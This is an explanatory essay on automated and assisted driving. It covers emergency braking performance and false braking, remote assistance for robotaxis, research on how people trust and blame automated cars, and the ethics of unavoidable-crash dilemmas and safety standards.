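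Early accounts of a crash can be misleading, because a driver-assistance system that was on during a trip was not necessarily in control at the end. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance when it hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of crashes linked to Tesla's assistance systems since 2016. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports a case in which the driver had taken over.

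### Braking for a driver who hasn't

With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the machine brakes at the last moment. In a 2017 comparison of police-reported crashes, IIHS found that cars with a collision warning alone had 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes than the same models without it, and cars that also braked by themselves had 50% fewer. A warning alone helps only if the driver responds in time, which probably explains much of the difference.

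The benefit is smaller for pedestrians. IIHS later found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars whose systems could detect pedestrians, but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night, where drivers most need help.

The other weakness appears at high speed. At 30 mph, the car must start braking 0.96 s before impact to stop in time, and the driver can still swerve until about 0.9 s before impact. The system can therefore wait until it is almost too late to swerve and still reduce the impact speed to about 7 mph. At 67 mph, it must start braking 2.1 s before impact to stop in time, when the driver may still be planning to change lanes. If it waits until 0.9 s before impact, the car hits at about 51 mph.

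The Ford in San Antonio had emergency braking switched on, but the system detected no hazard. The NTSB concluded that a stationary car at night, approached at highway speed, was probably beyond the system's capabilities. If the Ford in Philadelphia had been travelling at the 45 mph limit, its systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact. Yet Ford let drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and, according to NTSB (2026), let them set BlueCruise's speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

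### Braking for nothing

Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, and it may persuade drivers to switch the system off. In 2024 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of about 3 million Hondas after more than a thousand complaints that the cars had braked for no apparent reason. Complaints aren't enough to calculate the rate of false braking, because many drivers never report it and some who do may have missed a real hazard.

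Real emergencies are so rare that even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that every 100,000 miles, a car meets one emergency that needs automatic braking and passes a million harmless objects that could be mistaken for one, such as metal plates or parked cars on a bend. If the system wrongly brakes for one harmless object in 100,000, it brakes needlessly ten times for every real emergency. To reduce that to one needless stop for every ten emergencies, it must wrongly brake for only one harmless object in 10 million.

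Designers can demand stronger evidence, for example by requiring two kinds of sensor to agree or by waiting for several readings. At 67 mph, a car travels 3 m during each tenth of a second of waiting. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was an extreme version of this choice. Responding in stages loses less time, with a warning or light braking on weak evidence and full braking only when the evidence is strong.

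Some systems now steer as well. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* describes a feature released in September 2026 that can switch on Full Self-Driving (FSD) when braking alone may not prevent a frontal collision. For frontal collisions, it works only on highways at speeds below 85 mph, and not if it detects pedestrians, cyclists or a slippery road. The car then ignores the accelerator and light braking, and the driver must turn the wheel firmly to regain control.

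This prevents a startled driver from accidentally cancelling a good manoeuvre, but it also makes a bad one harder to stop. A mistaken swerve can be worse than mistaken braking because it may take the car into another lane. Teslarati's only evidence is an owner's video of a car avoiding a kerb, which isn't enough to judge how often the feature responds correctly.

### What the rules require

The European Union has required all new cars to have automatic emergency braking for other vehicles since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The UN technical rule for these systems requires them to work at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), though many cars have systems that also work at higher speeds.

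The US standard is more demanding but applies later. When NHTSA issued the standard in 2024, the agency gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. New cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, brake for an imminent collision at up to 90 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also pass tests for false braking, such as driving over a steel plate and between two parked cars. According to the NTSB, the standard covers circumstances like those of the two Ford crashes.

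The United States has no equivalent standard for monitoring drivers who use assistance systems, and the NTSB says one is urgently needed. A car could therefore meet the new braking rule and still let its driver look away for most of a trip.

### Advice from a remote worker

A robotaxi has no driver to alert, but it can contact a person in an operations centre. Waymo says its remote workers respond to queries from the car or suggest a path, while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. A worker might confirm that a road is closed or recognise that an officer is waving the car through.

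Remote driving is different, because the worker controls the car directly over a radio link. Tesla's remote operators were driving in two of the robotaxi crashes described earlier, and Motorhead has since counted five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports. A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and at 30 mph the car travels 1.3 m in every 0.1 s of that delay. If the link fails, the car needs to be able to stop safely by itself.

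A worker who receives a call also has to work out what is happening. Suppose this takes 10 s, in line with the time Lu and colleagues' participants needed to learn the layout of a scene, and the car must then be able to stop gently at 2 m/s². If it keeps its speed while it waits, it needs

*d* = *v*·(10 s) + *v*²/(2 × 2 m/s²)

That is about 180 m at 30 mph and 525 m at 67 mph. A city street may have that much room, but a car on a freeway would often have to slow down before it got an answer. If a child runs out 20 m ahead of a car doing 30 mph, the car reaches her in 1.5 s, before a worker could make sense of the picture.

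Remote advice is most useful when the car can wait safely, such as at a junction where police are directing traffic. The advice can still be wrong, because a narrow camera view may leave out children beside a school bus, or a remote worker handling many calls may answer too quickly. The car should therefore keep checking for people even after the worker tells it to go.

### Who should act in which emergency

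When a collision is imminent and the obstacle is clear, the machine should brake, regardless of who has been driving. It responds sooner than a person who has been reading, and braking rarely depends on knowing what other road users intend. An automatic swerve needs stronger evidence, because the system must also establish that the space beside the car is free.

A person in the driver's seat is more useful when a problem develops over 10 seconds or more, such as a closed lane visible well ahead. They can help only if the car alerts them early or they have been watching the road. A remote worker can do a similar job when the car is stationary or moving slowly.

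The hardest case is an ambiguous scene at high speed, such as a row of cones across a freeway or an oncoming car that may or may not turn back. A person who has not been watching can't understand it in time, and a remote worker certainly can't. The driving system has to make the first decision by itself, and it can often gain time by slowing down before it has interpreted the scene.

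## How people trust and blame automated drivers

People usually decide how much to leave to an automated driver well before an emergency, when they get into a robotaxi or look away from the road with an assistance system on. If they misjudge the system, they may have no time to correct the mistake.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that somebody or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences whether a person actually relies on a system, but so do other factors, such as workload and self-confidence. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. For a driver, this means relying on the system only as far as it performs well in the current situation.

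The drivers on the test track who watched their car run into an object, expecting it to steer away, trusted it too much. Drivers can also trust automation too little, as when someone switches off automatic emergency braking after two needless stops and later hits a pedestrian the system would have detected. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes a more ordinary case of undertrust, in which people keep driving themselves although the automation would drive more safely.

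Average trust is a poor measure of calibration. If a system handles 99% of conflicts in clear weather but only 60% in fog, and one conflict in ten happens in fog, it handles about 95% overall. Someone who expects 95% in all weather is right on average but relies on the system far too much in fog. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which concerns AI in general, argues that people need to recognise when a system is reliable and adjust their trust accordingly, and that changing their average level of trust is not enough.

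### How trust falls and recovers

Kraus et al. measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in two simulator experiments. Trust grew over the first uneventful minutes, fell after a malfunction, and recovered as the car kept driving without errors. It did not fall among people who had received clear information about the system beforehand, presumably because they learned less from the malfunction.

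Losing trust in an automated car after a fault is easier to justify than regaining it later. If a fault appears at random once every 1,000 miles on average, an unrepaired car has a 95% chance of covering the next 50 miles without showing it again. Driving that far without trouble is therefore almost no evidence that the fault has gone. A software update might be a good reason to trust the car again, but only if somebody has tested it.

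Greater reliability can also make people worse at noticing errors. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in a simulated car that approached a foggy junction and advised them to brake or carry on, in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*. The advice was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Participants trusted the more reliable systems more but were less aware of the scene around them. Trust was also higher in trials designed around false alarms than in those designed around missed pedestrians. These results are tentative because each reliability group had only ten people, but the loss of awareness fits what happens to drivers who supervise a system and seldom have to intervene.

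People also carry trust over from one automated car to another. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) asked 206 British people about traffic incidents involving either an automated car or a human driver. Participants' trust in the automated car afterwards correlated at about 0.6 with their prior opinion of the technology. For human drivers, the equivalent correlation was 0.1 to 0.3, so people seemed to judge the human driver more as an individual.

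Cars running the same software share its faults, so it is reasonable to treat them as one driver. It is less reasonable to judge another company's cars by those faults, but the public may do so anyway. In American Automobile Association polls, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in an automated vehicle rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

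### Whether explanations help

A car might help people match their trust to its reliability by explaining what it is doing. An explanation that only makes people feel better about the car could make their trust less accurate, so researchers need to check whether people rely on the system less when it is wrong.

The evidence from AI in general is discouraging. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without judging the explanation's content. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

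Results from studies of driving are less clear. In preliminary results from a large online study, *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) reports that trust depended on both the driving scenario and the amount of information the car displayed. This shows that information can change trust, but not that the change was warranted. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) tested the effect of wrong explanations. After repeated errors, participants felt they understood automated vehicles' decisions less well, but their general trust in the vehicles hardly changed.

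Participants may have been right to treat the car's driving and its explanations separately. A car can drive well and describe its driving badly, as the mismatches between Alpamayo-R1's paths and its stated reasoning show. But the poor explanations may also have been a warning of poor driving that participants ignored.

People may also trust a car too much because it talks fluently. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that a good conversation after a failed manoeuvre could restore a passenger's acceptance before the driving has improved. It recommends observing what people later let the car do, as well as asking how they feel about it.

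*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* favours making people stop and ask why a recommendation might be wrong. Nobody can do that in the 1.5 s before a collision, but a driver could do it before setting off if the car gave a clear warning that it often fails to detect stationary vehicles at high speed, or that fog is forecast on the route.

### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a representative sample of Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% of the 873 people who answered would accept a car that was 10% safer. Another 872 people answered the same question about a human ride-hailing driver. At 75% or 90% safer than average, the human driver was more widely accepted than the self-driving car.

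People demand so much of automated cars partly because they think they drive very well themselves. The median respondent believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving more highly demanded more of the car. The robotaxis in the IIHS comparison had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, so by that measure they would be about as safe as the typical American believes their own driving to be.

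Vanity explains only part of this, because most people can be safer than the mean driver. For example, if a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes and everyone drives the same distance, the other nine tenths crash 44% less than average. But at most half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, and in a second survey of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

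Shariff and colleagues then tried to correct the bias. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves, using driving as one example. Participants' ratings of their own safety fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human drivers. Their demands on automated cars did not change detectably. Overrating one's own safety is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of those demands, even though the two are correlated.

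These answers are about hypothetical cars, and most respondents had presumably never ridden in an automated one. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that nervous passengers often become comfortable quickly, and then possibly trust the car too much. A survey threshold poorly predicts who will ride in a robotaxi once their neighbours use one every day. It is also a poor safety standard, because it measures what people would accept rather than what would protect them or others on the street.

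### When person and machine make the same mistake

When two drivers share control of a car, people may blame either or both for a crash. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described fatal crashes to participants in five studies. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first made an error. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

In one version, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who swerved, with no reliable difference between a person and a machine. In the other version, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Participants consistently blamed the person more than the machine, whichever role the person had. The table shows how much more they blamed the person when a person and a machine shared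 the car.

| Study | People | What they read | Extra blame for the person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The gap arose because people blamed the machine less when it had a human partner. In the second study, participants rated the machine's blame and causal responsibility at 75.6 when it drove alone, but at 59.5 when a person was supposed to be supervising it, although it made the same error in both cases. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggest that governments set the safety standards instead.

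These studies firmly establish the direction of the effect, but not its size. When the fifth study repeated the fourth with a more representative sample, the gap shrank by three quarters to 2.6 points, which would hardly sway a jury by itself.

People may blame supervising drivers more than they deserve. People are bad at watching a system that rarely fails, and they need seconds to respond when it does. *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) reports a study in which participants put most of the blame on drivers of partly automated cars for crashes that the researchers thought the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

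Other experiments seem to contradict Awad and colleagues. Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes one in which participants blamed the automation and its maker more than the driver. Zhang and colleagues point out that the descriptions attributed the machine's crash to a "malfunction" and the person's to "inattentiveness", so participants were not comparing the same mistake, which may explain the result.

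### What people expect of each driver

When there is only one driver, blame seems to depend on what people think the driver should have been able to do. Zhang and colleagues had participants read about six kinds of incident. Half believed the driver was an automated system with an impeccable safety record, and half believed it was an experienced person with an equally good record. Participants blamed the automated system more than the person in five of the six, including one where a child ran out from between parked cars.

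The exception was when pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, where participants blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human driver to work out that passengers may cross, but expect a machine to be better at reacting to something sudden.

A follow-up experiment tested this on another 200 people by changing the clues. In one scene, a pedestrian faced the road before stepping out. In the matching scene, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road. In another pair, a lorry replaced the bus. Participants tended to blame the human driver more when the clues were strong and the machine more when they were weak. The interaction was small and only just statistically significant, but it was in the predicted direction.

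These expectations match the strengths of the two kinds of driver fairly well, but they may lead the public to excuse too much. A company that puts a car on streets with school buses should have prepared it for children crossing, and it benefits unfairly if the public does not expect machines to understand buses.

Participants also judged the same manoeuvre by how it turned out. In the scene with the child, the car always swerved left. In one ending it missed everything, in another it hit a parked car, and in a third the passenger was also hurt. Across the six incidents, participants blamed the machine more than the person only when there was a collision. The decision was no worse in those cases, so some of the extra blame was for bad luck, much like hindsight bias.

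People can come to blame a self-driving car and a human driver equally once they know more about a crash. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) told 2,647 people about a collision at a junction and gave them almost no information about its cause. The self-driving car scored 64.0 for blame and a human taxi driver 59.8. The scores no longer differed once participants learned whether the driver had meant to crash, could have foreseen it, was capable of preventing it and had tried to. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) likewise found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

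Participants in Stojilović and colleagues' study gave the self-driving car's company 68.4 points of blame and the taxi driver's company 34.8. This makes sense because a taxi company doesn't decide how its driver reacts to a child in the road, whereas somebody designed, trained or at least approved the car's software.

Marchant (2020) expects jurors to be especially harsh on automated vehicles, while Awad and colleagues expect them to be too lenient. Both could be right, because Marchant considers crashes that the machine should have avoided by itself, while Awad's team considers crashes where a person shares the blame. Neither prediction comes from real trials. A Korean experiment registered as *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025) is somewhat closer to a trial. In it, 4,200 people act as mock judges and another 2,000 judge the same crashes without legal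 language. The experiment varies who was driving and whether better safety technology could have prevented the crash.

### Crashes in which every option harms someone

In the cases so far, somebody could have avoided the harm. Philosophers have paid more attention to crashes where some harm is unavoidable. Suppose a car is too close to a group of pedestrians to stop, and can avoid them only by driving onto a pavement where one person is standing.

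A human driver in an emergency has perhaps a second to react and will probably act before thinking. We may regret the result, but we don't usually say the driver chose who should die. The philosopher Patrick Lin has argued that an automated car is different because its designers decide in advance, with months to think and no panic to excuse them. If they program the car to swerve into a bystander, the decision looks premeditated, and it applies to every car with that software.

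Designers decide in advance while drivers react in the moment, but this real difference is less sharp than it sounds. Drivers also make choices in advance, for instance when they drive fast past a school. And designers rarely write a rule about bystanders. They set penalties for many kinds of outcome, or train a network on examples. What the car does on a particular street depends on those penalties or that training, and on uncertain predictions. Designers are still responsible if they decline to consider the matter, because a car that always brakes in its lane is also following a policy that somebody approved.

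The fact that an automated car's choices are programmed in advance may not fully explain how people feel about such crashes. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found in two experiments that participants judged a human driver's action morally better than the same action by an automated car. Making the car seem more human reduced this gap, which should not have happened if participants objected only to programming the choice in advance.

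The largest study of these dilemmas is the Moral Machine, an online experiment also led by Edmond Awad and published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups varied in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally, and some included pets. Awad's team used about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories to calculate how much each characteristic affected the choice. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any country.

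Critics' first objection is that the website told people exactly who would die. A real car can only estimate each person's chance of dying, and these chances can reverse the answer. Suppose braking towards five people gives each a 4% chance of being killed, while swerving at speed gives one bystander a 60% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 for braking and 0.6 for swerving, so the car should brake towards the larger group.

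Julian De Freitas and other critics add that such dilemmas are very rare and that a car could hardly recognise one in time. A car with enough control to choose whom to hit can usually slow down, which helps everyone in front of it. The Moral Machine excluded that option by presenting a car whose brakes had failed but whose steering still worked.

Defenders of the study reply that it was meant to reveal values, and that an experiment can isolate a value without resembling ordinary driving. Even if a real dilemma arose only once in a billion miles, a country whose drivers cover 3 trillion miles a year would have 3,000 of them each year.

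A better reply, made by several of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, concerns ordinary driving. When a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, its software has to set how much room to leave on each side. Moving 30 cm towards the lorry makes the cyclist a little safer and the passengers a little less safe. Nobody faces certain death and the car has plenty of time, but over millions of such passes the choice affects who gets hurt. The example shows that designers have to decide how to share out risk, but not that they need to know whether strangers prefer to save an athlete or an executive.

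Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected choices of that kind in 2017. When a crash is unavoidable, its rules forbid any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It is also "prohibited to offset victims against one another", in the wording quoted by Awad and colleagues, and those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people. But the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. This seems to mean that a car may brake in whatever way is likely to hurt the fewest people, but may not steer into a bystander on the pavement to save a group.

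Visitors to the Moral Machine often favoured the young, which these rules forbid. Their votes don't show that the commission was wrong, since a majority can favour something unfair. Under the ban, a car can still use age to predict behaviour, because this doesn't involve judging whose life is worth more. For example, it can slow down near a child because children are more likely than adults to run into the road.

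### Average outcomes and avoidable failures

Suppose that human drivers in some region would kill 100 people and that automated cars covering the same miles would kill 40. The argument for judging the cars by their average outcome is that 60 more people would be alive. Those people make no headlines because nobody can tell who they are, but their lives matter just as much. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND report, which estimated that introducing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

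That estimate depends on people using the cars and on the cars improving with experience. A regulator would also have to know that the cars were 10% safer, and it could take billions of miles of driving to show that they reduce deaths by that much. Even Waymo's record is too short to show whether its cars reduce deaths.

The opposing argument starts with an individual death. Suppose one of the 40 people killed died because the car drove past a school bus with its stop arm out, when any attentive person would have stopped. Her family can fairly say that the car's good record elsewhere is irrelevant, just as a court would not accept 20 years of careful driving as an excuse for running a red light. The people saved are also different from those killed, so the benefit to the first group does not compensate the second.

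An accurate average can also hide a danger. For example, if one mile in 10,000 passes a stopped school bus and human drivers are equally risky on every mile, an automated car could be ten times as dangerous as a human driver beside buses, 80% safer everywhere else, and still 79.9% safer overall. Children getting off the bus would face the higher risk. A single failure may be the first evidence of such a fault, which every car with the same software shares.

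Some of the anger at single failures is harder to defend. People react especially badly to harm from something meant to protect them. In an experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid being harmed by the vaccine itself, and a public that treats automated cars the same way will accept more deaths than necessary.

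People can also stretch the definition of an avoidable failure until no car could meet the standard. Marchant notes that in almost any crash, somebody can argue that the automated car should have detected the danger and avoided it. A fairer test compares the car's response with what an attentive person could have done with the information available at the time. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus fails this test even if nobody is hurt, but it may pass in a crash that kills a pedestrian if another car threw her into its path.

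The average safety record of automated cars is the better guide to whether they should replace human drivers in a given place, because refusing a safer driver also leads to deaths. A good average does not excuse a failure that an attentive person would have avoided. Such failures are the better guide to what a company must repair, whom it must compensate and where its cars should stop operating until the problem is fixed. California's regulator took roughly this approach in November 2026, when it banned Waymo from freeways after its cars kept entering closed lanes, but let them keep driving in the cities where their record was good.
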